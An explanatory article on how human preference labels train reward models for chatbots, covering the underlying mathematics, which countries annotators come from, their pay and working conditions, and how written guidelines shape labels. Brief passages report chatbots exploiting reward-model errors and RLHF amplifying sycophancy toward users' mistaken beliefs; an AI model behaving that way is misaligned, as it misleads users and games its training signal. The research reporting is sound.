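# Who labels the preference data that trains AI models, and how far their own values reach the model

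## How does one person's choice become part of a reward model?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as programs that predict the next word of a text. Developers turn them into assistants through further training, based partly on choices made by people who read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference pair. Developers use a large collection of these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score predicting whether people would prefer it. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

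According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular chatbots. These annotators, people paid to judge, rank or write model answers, work from written guidelines on what counts as a better answer. The preference pair looks the same whether an annotator picked the shorter of two answers to follow a rule, because of a taste common among people from the same place, or by clicking carelessly at the end of a shift.

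### From base model to chatbot

Most descriptions of RLHF still follow the recipe for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built it from GPT-3.

GPT-3 served as the base model, which is a language model that has learned from large amounts of text but has not yet been trained on demonstrations or preferences. A base model does little besides continue text. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, a convention on plant varieties and some calendar trivia. The engineers who select the training text make the choices at this stage, and preference annotators are not yet involved.

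Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and engineers train the base model to imitate them. Many of these answers now come from other models.

Collecting the preference pairs involves more people than any other stage. Company staff write the guidelines, which settle some conflicts in advance. OpenAI's researchers, for example, put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. A vendor recruits the annotators. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose among applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task, so the company's judgment shaped the data before anyone labelled a pair. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. The annotator then reads the answers and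 chooses between them. When the guidelines didn't cover an edge case, InstructGPT's annotators could ask the researchers in a shared chat room.

A reviewer at the vendor or the company accepts or rejects the work. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, and the buyer expects to throw away a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. A rejected choice never reaches the reward model, and annotators who want more work have a reason to guess what the reviewer would pick.

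OpenAI's engineers made the reward model by removing the fine-tuned model's final layer, which produces words, and training the rest to output a single number. A reward model built this way starts with any leanings the base model had.

Reinforcement learning is the last stage. The chatbot answers another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators judge nothing at this stage, but engineers still decide how strongly to optimize the chatbot for the reward model's scores.

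Training has become more complex since 2022. Leading developers now run many rounds of training, reward math answers that a program can verify as correct, and use AI feedback, which is preference labels from a model instead of a person. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI labels in the newest models is unknown. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that some developers use to train the chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. This method has the same mathematical objective, so the arithmetic below applies to it too.

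### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a score r and ties the scores to the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Only the gap between the scores affects the probability, so adding ten to both changes nothing. Rearranging the formula gives the gap that fits a set of choices: r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of choosing A. If 70% of annotators choose A, the fitted gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

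Training reaches that gap through many small adjustments. Each choice contributes only one, which is larger when the reward model gave that choice a lower probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a 70% chance. An annotator who picks A widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.3, and one who picks B narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.7. Seventy choices of A and thirty of B then cancel exactly (70 × 0.3 = 30 × 0.7), so the gap settles at 0.85.

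In practice, a company rarely asks a hundred people about the same pair. Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single annotator because of cost. The 70% comes from many similar pairs. If annotators pick the more apologetic answer in 70% of the pairs whose answers differ mainly in how much they apologise, the reward model learns to score the more apologetic answer about 0.85 higher. A choice about one prompt therefore affects scores on prompts that no annotator has seen.

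An annotator can also contribute many pairs at once. OpenAI asked its annotators to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, all from one person. When the researchers shuffled these pairs into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

Annotators often mark how much better an answer is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually keep only which answer was better. A 70% share for A also doesn't show why annotators chose it. Seven in ten might firmly prefer A while three firmly prefer B. All ten might prefer A but choose at random 60% of the time (40% deliberate choices of A, plus half of the random ones). Or everyone might lean mildly towards A. The fitted gap is 0.85 in each case, so a reward model trained on pooled choices from groups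 that disagree reflects only that one number.

### Why a slight preference can grow

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that a chatbot rewarded only for high scores could collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit errors in the reward model. Engineers therefore train the chatbot to maximize its average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so a small β means a weak penalty.

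This target has an exact best solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* derives in an appendix:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Rearranging the terms shows that the target equals a constant minus β times the divergence between the new model and the distribution on the right-hand side. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best new model is that distribution.

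The division by β is what makes small preferences grow. Take a starting model that gives answers A and B equally often, and a reward model that fits the annotators' choices perfectly. The ideal result of training is then:

| Annotators choosing A | Chatbot gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
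| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

The chatbot reproduces the annotators' split only at β = 1. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They use the 80% case at β = 0.1 as an example, and make the same point about two synonyms. A person may hardly care which one appears in a sentence, but the ideal result of training is a chatbot that uses one of them nearly all the time.

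The starting model also affects the result, but less so when β is small. Suppose it gives answer A only once in a hundred times. If 70% of annotators prefer A and β is 0.1, the ideal result still gives A 98% of the time. But an answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero, because the ideal result is calculated by multiplying each answer's starting probability. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes how training can wipe out a minority preference when the starting model is this lopsided.

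Real training falls short of the limit these figures mark. Algorithms such as PPO, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, only approximate the ideal solution, and they come close to it only when they run nearly to completion. The scores are also estimates. Telling a 51% preference from an even split takes roughly 10,000 relevant comparisons, and if the reward model gets the direction wrong, training enlarges the error just as it would enlarge a real preference. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied the tendency of chatbots to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. They proved that, in the ideal case, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the starting model's answers that show it have, on average, a higher weight exp(r / β) than its other answers. Optimisation enlarges a bias already in the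 reward rather than creating one, so when a reward model is trained on human choices, they look for the source of the bias in the labels.

### What one label contains

Suppose a user asks for a message of at most 60 words declining a cousin's wedding invitation, and an annotator compares two drafts. Five things can decide which draft the annotator labels as better.

1. **What the guidelines dictate.** If they state that an answer over the requested length loses, a draft of 90 words loses, whatever the annotator thinks of it.
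2. **What nearly everyone would judge.** A draft that congratulates the cousin on a new baby is wrong, and no rule is necessary to see it.
3. **What a group shares.** People raised in one place may expect a reason, an apology and a blessing for the couple, where people elsewhere find all that stiff.
4. **What is peculiar to one person.** This annotator cannot stand exclamation marks.
5. **Noise.** The annotator misread a line, or was tired, or favoured the draft that happened to stand on the left.

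When thousands of labels are combined, random noise shrinks the gaps between drafts' scores without favoring either draft. Personal quirks are mostly diluted. Suppose 40 annotators label equal amounts, and one always rejects exclamation marks while the other 39 don't care. Drafts without exclamation marks then win 51% of the time. Shared tastes add up. If half of the 40 choose the more apologetic draft 70% of the time and the rest are indifferent, that draft wins 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the ideal chatbot would turn those shares into 62% and 98%. Where a vendor recruits can therefore matter more than any single recruit, provided that the guidelines leave room for taste.

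The rate of disagreement alone does not show why annotators disagree. Pairs of InstructGPT annotators chose the same answer in about 73% of comparisons. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate in an Anthropic preference dataset and add that researchers attribute much of it to random noise.

Showing annotators the same pair again weeks later helps to isolate the noise in their choices. If an annotator chooses differently the second time, the first choice probably did not express a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* for building such checks into preference datasets. In their experiments, dropping the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts, which suggests that inconsistency is not always harmless random noise.

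Their paper also describes a problem that repeated labeling doesn't detect. Two annotators can each be consistent while one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The apparent clash of values may come from a gap in the guidelines, which a clearer definition might close.

### The instruction effect and the annotator effect

Lambert raises the open question of whether professional annotators who are told to follow a set of preferences do so or follow "their innate values". Answering it requires separately measuring how much labels change when the same annotators get different guidelines (the instruction effect) and how much they change when different annotators get the same guidelines (the annotator effect).

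To measure how instructions affect labels, a researcher can randomly assign annotators to different guidelines and have everyone label the same items. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) did this with 60 annotators and 200 Twitter posts in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Annotators asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those given only a short definition of hate speech and 93.7% for those given detailed guidelines. Sorting posts into hateful and not hateful is simpler than comparing two long answers, so detailed guidelines may not raise agreement by the same amount for preference pairs.

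The other option is to keep the same annotators and give them new items each time, so that memory does not interfere. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a study of how to curate preference data, had the same annotators label three comparable sets of pairs under three procedures. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the resulting reward model by 0.4 points. Adding both guidelines and notes on each task raised the gain to 1.1 points. Because the guidelines and notes were added together, their effects cannot be separated. The study also measured the quality of the reward model, not how many labels changed.

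An annotator effect is harder to isolate. Researchers can give the same pairs and guidelines to annotators from two countries, with several people labeling each pair and some pairs repeated to measure noise, then compare how often each group chooses A. But they can't randomly assign nationality as they can guidelines. Annotators in the two countries may also differ in age, schooling, pay, command of English and the vendor that screened them, and any of these differences could produce a gap that looks cultural.

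The effects of nationality and guidelines depend on each other, which is a reason to vary both in one experiment. Suppose that 70% of annotators in one country and 50% in another choose A under brief guidelines, and that 85% and 80% do under detailed ones. The gap between countries is 20 points with the brief guidelines and 5 with the detailed ones, and switching to the detailed guidelines raises the share choosing A by 15 points in the first country and 30 in the second. Researchers would conclude that nationality matters a lot if they used only the brief guidelines, and hardly at all if they used only the detailed ones. Training a separate reward model on each of the four sets of labels would show how much of each effect carries over to the models' scores.

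## Who labels preference data, and in which countries?

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published surveys of people who had judged their models' answers. The models are long out of date and some of the surveys are tiny. But unlike most later news reports, the surveys record the nationality or home country of people who definitely gave an AI company feedback on a language model.

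The oldest of these surveys comes from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained a model to summarise Reddit posts using nearly 65,000 choices between two summaries. OpenAI recruited the annotators through Upwork, Scale AI and another labelling service, Lionbridge, and later used Upwork and Scale AI again for InstructGPT.

| Project | People who answered | Nationality or country of residence |
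|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | 21 | 45% American, 30% Filipino, 5% each from five other countries |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | 19 of about 40 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, about 5% each from seven other countries |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless assistant (2022) | 28 | all in the United States |
| Anthropic, attempts to provoke harmful answers (2022) | 115 of 324 | all in the United States |
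| DeepMind, the Sparrow chatbot (2022) | 533 | all in the United Kingdom |

OpenAI's percentages come from very few people. The InstructGPT figures are consistent with 18 answers to the nationality question, so "22% Filipino" means four people and "17% American" means three. In the 2020 survey, 45% and 30% correspond to nine and six people. About 22 of the InstructGPT contractors gave no nationality, so the Filipino share of the whole team could be anywhere from 10% to 65%.

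OpenAI also asked about nationality, which doesn't show where someone lives, and its ethnicity categories were crude. Ten of the 19 InstructGPT respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian, although only four were Filipino. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian entry, so the Bangladeshis and the one Indian probably chose the closest option. Both OpenAI surveys were anonymous, so the published answers can't be matched to labels, and the four Filipinos may have produced half of the preference pairs or hardly any.

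Anthropic's group of 28 is more informative here because its members gave more than 80% of the feedback in their project. If they shared a preference on something the guidelines left open, the reward model's training data contained few choices by other people to offset it.

Only some labelling teams fit the common picture of preference labelling as work that American companies send to poorer countries. The InstructGPT team does, as 14 of the 18 labellers who gave a nationality came from outside the United States and Canada. The 2020 team half fits, and the Anthropic and DeepMind groups don't fit at all.

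### From the AI company to the annotator

OpenAI's early annotators worked closely with its researchers. In the summarisation project, the company paid them by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. The researchers held office hours, sometimes made video calls to discuss disagreements, and dismissed the annotators who performed worst. Of the 19 people who answered the InstructGPT survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair and two were neutral, though satisfied annotators may have been more likely to reply.

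Other people who worked for Scale AI in the same years describe a very different experience. Scale AI owned Remotasks, a platform where freelancers signed up online and earned money per task. Tan and Cabato (2023), in *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in ‘digital sweatshops’*, traced how it operated in the Philippines. In 2019, Scale AI set up a local company there, Smart Ecosystem Philippines, with several hundred salaried staff. It rented offices and recruited freelancers, including about 900 who worked in shifts in a narrow five-storey building in Cagayan de Oro. Others worked at home or in internet cafes.

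The freelancers told the reporters that their work went through several levels of review before teams in the United States evaluated it. Freelancers whose work was rejected could have to redo the task, receive as little as 2% of the agreed sum, or receive nothing. Of 36 current and former freelancers, 34 said that Remotasks had delayed, cut or cancelled payments for finished work. One spent four hours on a task that should have paid $2 and got 30 cents. Scale AI replied that payment delays were "exceedingly rare" and that it was proud to pay a living wage.

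If Scale AI handled preference pairs in the same way, the annotator's country would only partly explain the labels. Freelancers in Cagayan de Oro would be guessing which responses reviewers in the United States would prefer, and their pay would depend on those guesses.

Competition between countries affects who does the work. Filipino freelancers said they could earn up to $200 a week at first. Around 2021, when Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela, the rate on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than one cent, according to a former employee of the local company. Many freelancers then earned less than the Philippine minimum wage of $6 to $10 a day, though they sometimes made more.

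### The record country by country

News reports often describe any of several jobs as "training AI", but these jobs differ greatly in how directly workers' values can reach a chatbot. People who write answers or choose between them shape the chatbot directly. Labels on toxic text usually train a filter, and boxes drawn around pedestrians in images help a self-driving car steer.

Kenya has had the most attention, largely because of one investigation. For *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) obtained internal documents from OpenAI and Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with offices in Nairobi. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text passages. About three dozen Kenyan workers read and labelled them, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

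These labels trained a detector of toxic text. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed this and said the company eventually built the detector into ChatGPT. The labels also helped OpenAI remove toxic passages from training data. Perrigo's report mentions no reward model and describes nobody comparing two answers. It therefore doesn't support the common claim that low-paid Kenyans taught ChatGPT its preferences through RLHF.

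The Kenyan workers' judgment could still have affected ChatGPT through filtering. A filter partly determines which text a base model is trained on and which answers users see, so a worker's idea of what counts as hate speech might affect borderline cases. OpenAI defined the task, but its definitions left some cases unclear. In March 2022 a Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence when a character's consent had become ambiguous, and the documents contain no reply.

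Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, while Sama's workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama put their pay at $1.46 to $3.74 and said that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Workers said they were expected to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. Sama ended its work for OpenAI ahead of schedule in early 2022. In January 2023 it announced that it would stop all text labelling and content moderation and concentrate on images.

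Sama's other Kenyan workers did little work on chatbots. CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* profiles Naftali Wambalo, a mathematics graduate who drew boxes around objects in photos and videos and labelled them. He also sorted violent and pornographic material from social media. Sama employed more than 3,000 people in Kenya, so the teams reading text for OpenAI were a very small part of its workforce there.

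Kenyans on Remotasks did copywriting, media labelling and "AI model training", according to *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024). That training could easily include choosing between answers, but Musau doesn't specify. Remotasks closed in Kenya in March 2024. Okinyi, a former Remotasks worker, writes in the interview collection *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* (2024) that the platform shut thousands of accounts in African countries that month. The technology journalist Gold, citing the news site Rest of World, lists Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan as countries that lost access.

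Some Kenyans kept working through Outlier, another Scale AI platform. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes how reporters posed as the owner of a European account and advertised for people to work on it, and six Kenyans answered. One, "Victor", said he trained large language models in mathematics, chemistry and biology through an account registered in Canada, whose owner kept half of the money. Another showed images of work he had done through an Italian account. Both were selling their services, so they had reason to exaggerate. Neither said whether he compared answers, wrote them or checked them for mistakes.

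The evidence from the Philippines is almost the opposite. Both OpenAI surveys include Filipinos among the annotators who compared answers, but only ten responses in all came from them. Remotasks had a far larger workforce there, at least 10,000 people by former employees' estimate, but Tan and Cabato's report describes them doing other work. They distinguished pedestrians from palm trees in driving videos, labelled images of politicians and celebrities, and edited text to keep language models from producing gibberish. This editing is more like writing example answers than choosing between answers.

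Four InstructGPT survey respondents were from Bangladesh, as many as from the Philippines. This is surprising because Bangladesh rarely comes up in discussions of this work, but four people is a small sample.

Early reports on Venezuelan workers describe labelling images for self-driving cars. CBS News lists Venezuela with India, Kenya and the Philippines as countries where people do this kind of labelling, and the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which workers research their own workplaces, includes Venezuelans. Neither source shows that Venezuelans chose between chatbot answers. Some may have done so after Remotasks arrived, but their work on self-driving cars isn't evidence of it.

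For India, the only direct evidence of preference labelling is one respondent in each OpenAI survey. Indians do a great deal of related work, though. Sama employs people there, and a 2021 International Labour Organization study, cited by Tan and Cabato, attributed nearly half of the world's online freelance work to India and the Philippines. The InstructGPT survey also had one respondent each from Colombia, Brazil, Uruguay, Albania and Zimbabwe.

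Annotation work keeps appearing in new places. Le Monde diplomatique's *KI-proletarene i Kamerun* (2026) reports that large numbers of highly educated young people in Yaoundé, Cameroon's capital, annotate data for international AI platforms for very low pay and without rights. One of them, a student called "Boris" in the article, has spent his evenings for months in an internet cafe where an old generator keeps the connection running through power cuts. The article describes his work as refining data for AI training, which could mean any of the four kinds of work.

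Little preference labelling is documented in the country with the most coverage, and the evidence for other countries comes from a handful of survey answers. This pattern probably reflects how the information got out more than where the work happened. Perrigo relied on leaked payslips and four employees who had read deeply disturbing material. Workers who spend the day choosing the clearer of two emails have less reason to contact a reporter.

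### The move towards specialists

By 2023 Scale AI was looking for more contractors in the United States, partly to handle sensitive and specialised data for the Department of Defense, though most of its workforce still lived in Asia, Africa and Latin America. As chatbots improved, companies needed people who could tell whether a proof or a piece of code was correct or only looked correct. Surge AI, Mercor and Turing are among the firms that now recruit them.

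According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the workforce behind tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini includes laid-off corporate professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The news agency AFP reports that Outlier has listed work for experts in biology, in the Malay language and in computer coding in Spanish, at $30 to $50 an hour. Even $30 is about eight times the highest hourly figure that Sama gave for its Kenyan text workers, but the jobs differ in skill, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of location alone.

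Location does affect pay, however. AlgorithmWatch reports that Outlier pays according to what is customary in each country, so contractors in Europe or the United States earn much more than those in poorer countries. Indian accounts attract few buyers on the black market because they pay so little. AFP reports that most people who label data still live in low-wage countries, though the business is growing in America and Europe.

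Most annotators in the earlier projects already had degrees, so the change has not been from uneducated to educated workers. Of the 19 InstructGPT respondents, 17 had a university degree, including seven with a master's. About 85% of respondents in the 2020 survey had a degree, as did about 71% of Anthropic's 28 American annotators. According to AFP, the sociologist Antonio Casilli found that people who label data are generally between 18 and 30 and earn little for their level of education. Companies now seem to want a closer match between the annotator's field and the question.

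That match may matter less for values than the pay gap suggests. When a chemist marks an answer as wrong because it misstates a reaction, the label would probably be the same in Manila, Nairobi or Boston. Shared tastes can affect the label more when both answers are correct and the chemist has to choose between a blunt explanation and a gentle one. A team drawn from a few professions could share habits of style just as a team from one country could.

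### Worker organisations and lawsuits

Kenyan workers have organised more visibly than most. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports on the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health support and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. The workers he describes often earn a few dollars a day. The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to annotate pornography frame by frame, then work a second shift writing messages as the human behind AI sex chatbots. Two years after Remotasks left, Koebler still found that nearly everyone he spoke to in Nairobi had done data labelling or content moderation, or knew someone who had.

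The lawsuits mostly concern harmful material. CBS News reports that about 200 workers are suing Sama and Meta over working conditions that they say caused psychological harm. These cases are about moderation and similar work, so they provide little evidence about who labels preference pairs. *In Kenya's slums, they're doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) follows James Oyange, a former moderator for social media companies who took the job believing it was customer service and is trying to organise a union.

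Protest can change where companies recruit. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist, told CBS News that when workers push for protection, many companies shut down and move to a neighbouring country. Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform in Kenya as workers began to complain publicly. The timing fits her account, but Scale AI has not confirmed that the complaints were the reason, and Remotasks also left Nigeria and Pakistan that month. The decision removed thousands of people from the labelling pool at once, with no change to any guidelines.

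### What outsiders cannot check

Calculating what share of a current chatbot's preference pairs comes from Kenya, for example, would require the developer's list of vendors and each vendor's count of accepted pairs by annotator. Companies keep both secret. When Perrigo published his investigation, OpenAI did not disclose the names of its outsourcing firms, and Outlier doesn't reveal its clients, although AlgorithmWatch saw documents indicating that Google and Meta were among them. Rest of World's *Report reveals big tech’s secretive outsourcing practices exploiting African workers* (2025) reports an allegation that technology companies keep these arrangements secret to distance themselves from legal and ethical obligations to the workers. Non-disclosure agreements keep the workers from sharing this information themselves.

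Even complete vendor records could be wrong about workers' locations. Outlier's pay varies by country, so a worker in Nairobi can earn more by appearing to be in Toronto. AlgorithmWatch found sellers on Facebook and WhatsApp offering verified accounts together with residential proxies, which route a worker's traffic through a home internet connection in the right country. One seller said he obtained ten accounts a day, and another man said Outlier had blocked 40 of his. Some of the sellers were plainly swindlers (the reporters paid one $100 and never got an account), so their numbers are not reliable estimates of the size of the trade.

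Outlier says it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. An American student in Germany who works on the platform told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had begun to ban significantly more people. That could mean better enforcement, more fraud, or both.

Vendor records probably overstate how much of the work Europeans and North Americans do, because workers in poorer countries gain by posing as residents of richer ones and hardly anyone gains by doing the reverse. The size of this error is harder to judge than its direction, but part of the apparent move towards Western specialists may reflect Kenyans and Indians working under other people's names.

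The same error can hide part of an annotator effect. Suppose that 70% of Canadians and 50% of Kenyans prefer answer A under the same guidelines, and that Kenyans do a fifth of the work on accounts registered in Canada. Workers on those accounts would then choose A 66% of the time. A researcher who trusted the registered locations would measure a gap of 16 points between the countries instead of 20.

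## How much do the written guidelines decide?

Annotators with different tastes may still submit the same label if the company has told them what to prefer. OpenAI's researchers wanted something like this for InstructGPT. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes their statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". OpenAI could make the labels match those preferences more closely by choosing the annotators, instructing them and checking their work.

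### Choosing people who already agree

OpenAI screened candidates in four ways. It measured how often they agreed with its researchers about which text was sensitive, meaning likely to cause strong negative feelings. It compared their rankings of several answers to the same prompt with the researchers' rankings. The researchers also used a 1-to-7 scale to grade answers that candidates wrote to delicate prompts. Candidates then listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

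The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. These cutoffs were soft, and OpenAI made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results.

A cutoff like this can change the make-up of a team even if nobody asks where candidates come from. Suppose half of the candidates come from one place and agree with the researchers 80% of the time, while the other half come from another place and agree 70% of the time. Everyone labels 100 test items and needs 75 matches to pass. About 91% of the first group pass and about 16% of the second, so the team is 85% from the first group and 15% from the second. The labels of a Bangladeshi who passed OpenAI's screening are therefore weak evidence of what Bangladeshis in general prefer.

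OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used the answers to the question about cultural groups to look for a team that could together recognise many kinds of sensitive speech. Coyne sees a minor inconsistency here, because annotators who are supposed to copy the researchers' judgment don't need independent knowledge. But the two aims are compatible if the researchers wanted help with slurs they wouldn't have recognised themselves.

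Anthropic selected annotators differently for its helpful and harmless assistant. According to Coyne, it chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. It also let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely "as they see fit". But Anthropic's staff discussed hard cases with the annotators in a Slack channel, so some of the company's judgment probably reached the labels.

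### What the InstructGPT instructions settled

OpenAI published a long excerpt from the guidelines for its final evaluation, in which annotators compared finished models. It had revised its instructions several times before that.

Some rules leave little to the annotator's judgment. Annotators shouldn't assume that "football" means the American game or that "the president" means the American one. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer has to correct the premise, and "It's not totally clear" is not enough. Annotators who follow these rules will give the same label whatever their nationality or politics.

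The rules for conflicts are looser. For most tasks, annotators had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. OpenAI did not define "much" or "slightly". For borderline cases, it told annotators to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them, and to use their "best judgment". People's ideas of good customer service plausibly differ between countries, so annotators' own tastes can affect these choices in a way that the football rule prevents.

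OpenAI had told the same annotators to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, because it worried that a model trained on refusals might also turn down innocent requests.

Suppose a user wants an advertisement saying that a herbal tea cures insomnia. Draft A makes the claim in lively prose, while Draft B describes the tea as part of a calming evening and doesn't mention a cure. A labeler following the training instructions should prefer A because it does what the user asked, but one following the evaluation instructions should prefer B because A misleads people about a medical matter.

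If the change of instructions cuts the share of annotators choosing A from 70% to 30%, even though their values stay the same, the fitted gap between the scores goes from 0.85 in A's favour to 0.85 in B's. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that writes both drafts equally often, the ideal chatbot would go from writing A 99.98% of the time to 0.02%.

A reversal like this affects only pairs where the criteria conflict. Annotators marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment. Conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness may be more common because they can occur in any request for facts. OpenAI didn't publish labels for the same pairs under both sets of instructions, so we don't know how much the reversal affected InstructGPT.

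### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of labelling. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply one belief that the guidelines spell out, whether or not they share it. In descriptive labelling, they report their own beliefs, as in a survey. A social media company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

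If two annotators disagree under prescriptive guidelines, one of them has misapplied the rules or the rules are inadequate, and the company can fix either problem. Under descriptive guidelines, the disagreement may come from a mistake or from a real difference in belief, and the labels alone don't show which.

In their hate speech experiment, detailed guidelines raised agreement from about 73% to 94%, which shows how far a rule can override opinion. The raw percentages make the groups without detailed guidelines look more consistent than they were. Annotators in those groups gave most posts the same label, so they would have agreed about two-thirds of the time even if they had labelled at random at their group's overall rates. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.20 for annotators giving their personal opinions, 0.15 for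 those with only a short definition of hate speech and 0.78 for those with detailed guidelines. The first two groups also tended to disagree about the same posts, which suggests that people given only a brief definition fall back on their own views.

The researchers picked posts that had split earlier annotators, and recruited equal numbers of men and women to encourage disagreement. The guidelines would probably have made less difference on ordinary posts. All the annotators were based in the United Kingdom, so the experiment doesn't show whether detailed rules would close a gap between countries equally well.

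InstructGPT's guidelines mix the two kinds of labelling. The football rule is prescriptive, while telling labellers to use their "best judgment" comes close to asking for their opinion. Coyne notes that an annotator told to check whether answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, a personal view or community standards. Annotators may interpret the instruction differently, which he suggests partly explains the low agreement in many preference datasets. Röttger and colleagues warn that labels collected this way are neither a survey of people's beliefs nor a consistent encoding of one belief.

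### Experiments that change the instructions

Annotators also pick up patterns from the examples in guidelines, even when nobody meant those patterns as rules. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language models, most of them made up of questions written by crowdworkers. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed the same wording pattern, and about 60% of the collected items repeated it. For a dataset about how long events last, every example in the instructions used "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

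To check whether the examples caused the repetition, the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples. In one dataset, the share of questions using "how long" rose from 38% without examples to 68% with them. In the other, the share asking "What is the name" rose from 8% to 32%. The test was tiny, but the effect was large in both datasets. Because the students were writing questions, the result applies most directly to the sample answers that annotators write for supervised fine-tuning. It is less clear whether examples influence choices between two answers as strongly.

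In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) measured people's choices between routes in a simple driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. One route may collect more points within the clip shown, while another reflects better decisions for the long run. The researchers trained some people to judge routes by the points collected and others by the quality of the decisions. Each group's choices closely followed the standard it had learned, although the points at stake were the same.

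Just rewording the question had weaker effects, which were statistically significant only in some settings. Training also carried over poorly between games. When people learned a standard in one game and were asked to apply it in another, the researchers found no conformity to one of the standards, perhaps because the procedure was tiring. Preference annotators face a similar difficulty when a prompt looks nothing like the examples in their guidelines.

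Guidelines also work only if annotators read them. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) reviews decades of survey research and reports that people tend to skip instructions and rarely open definitions, especially when they think they already know what a word means. Most annotators probably think they know what "helpful" means. OpenAI's labelling screen for InstructGPT put extra information behind links or pop-ups for three of its questions. Still, the detailed guidelines in the hate speech experiment were also behind a link, and agreement could hardly have risen so much if annotators had ignored them.

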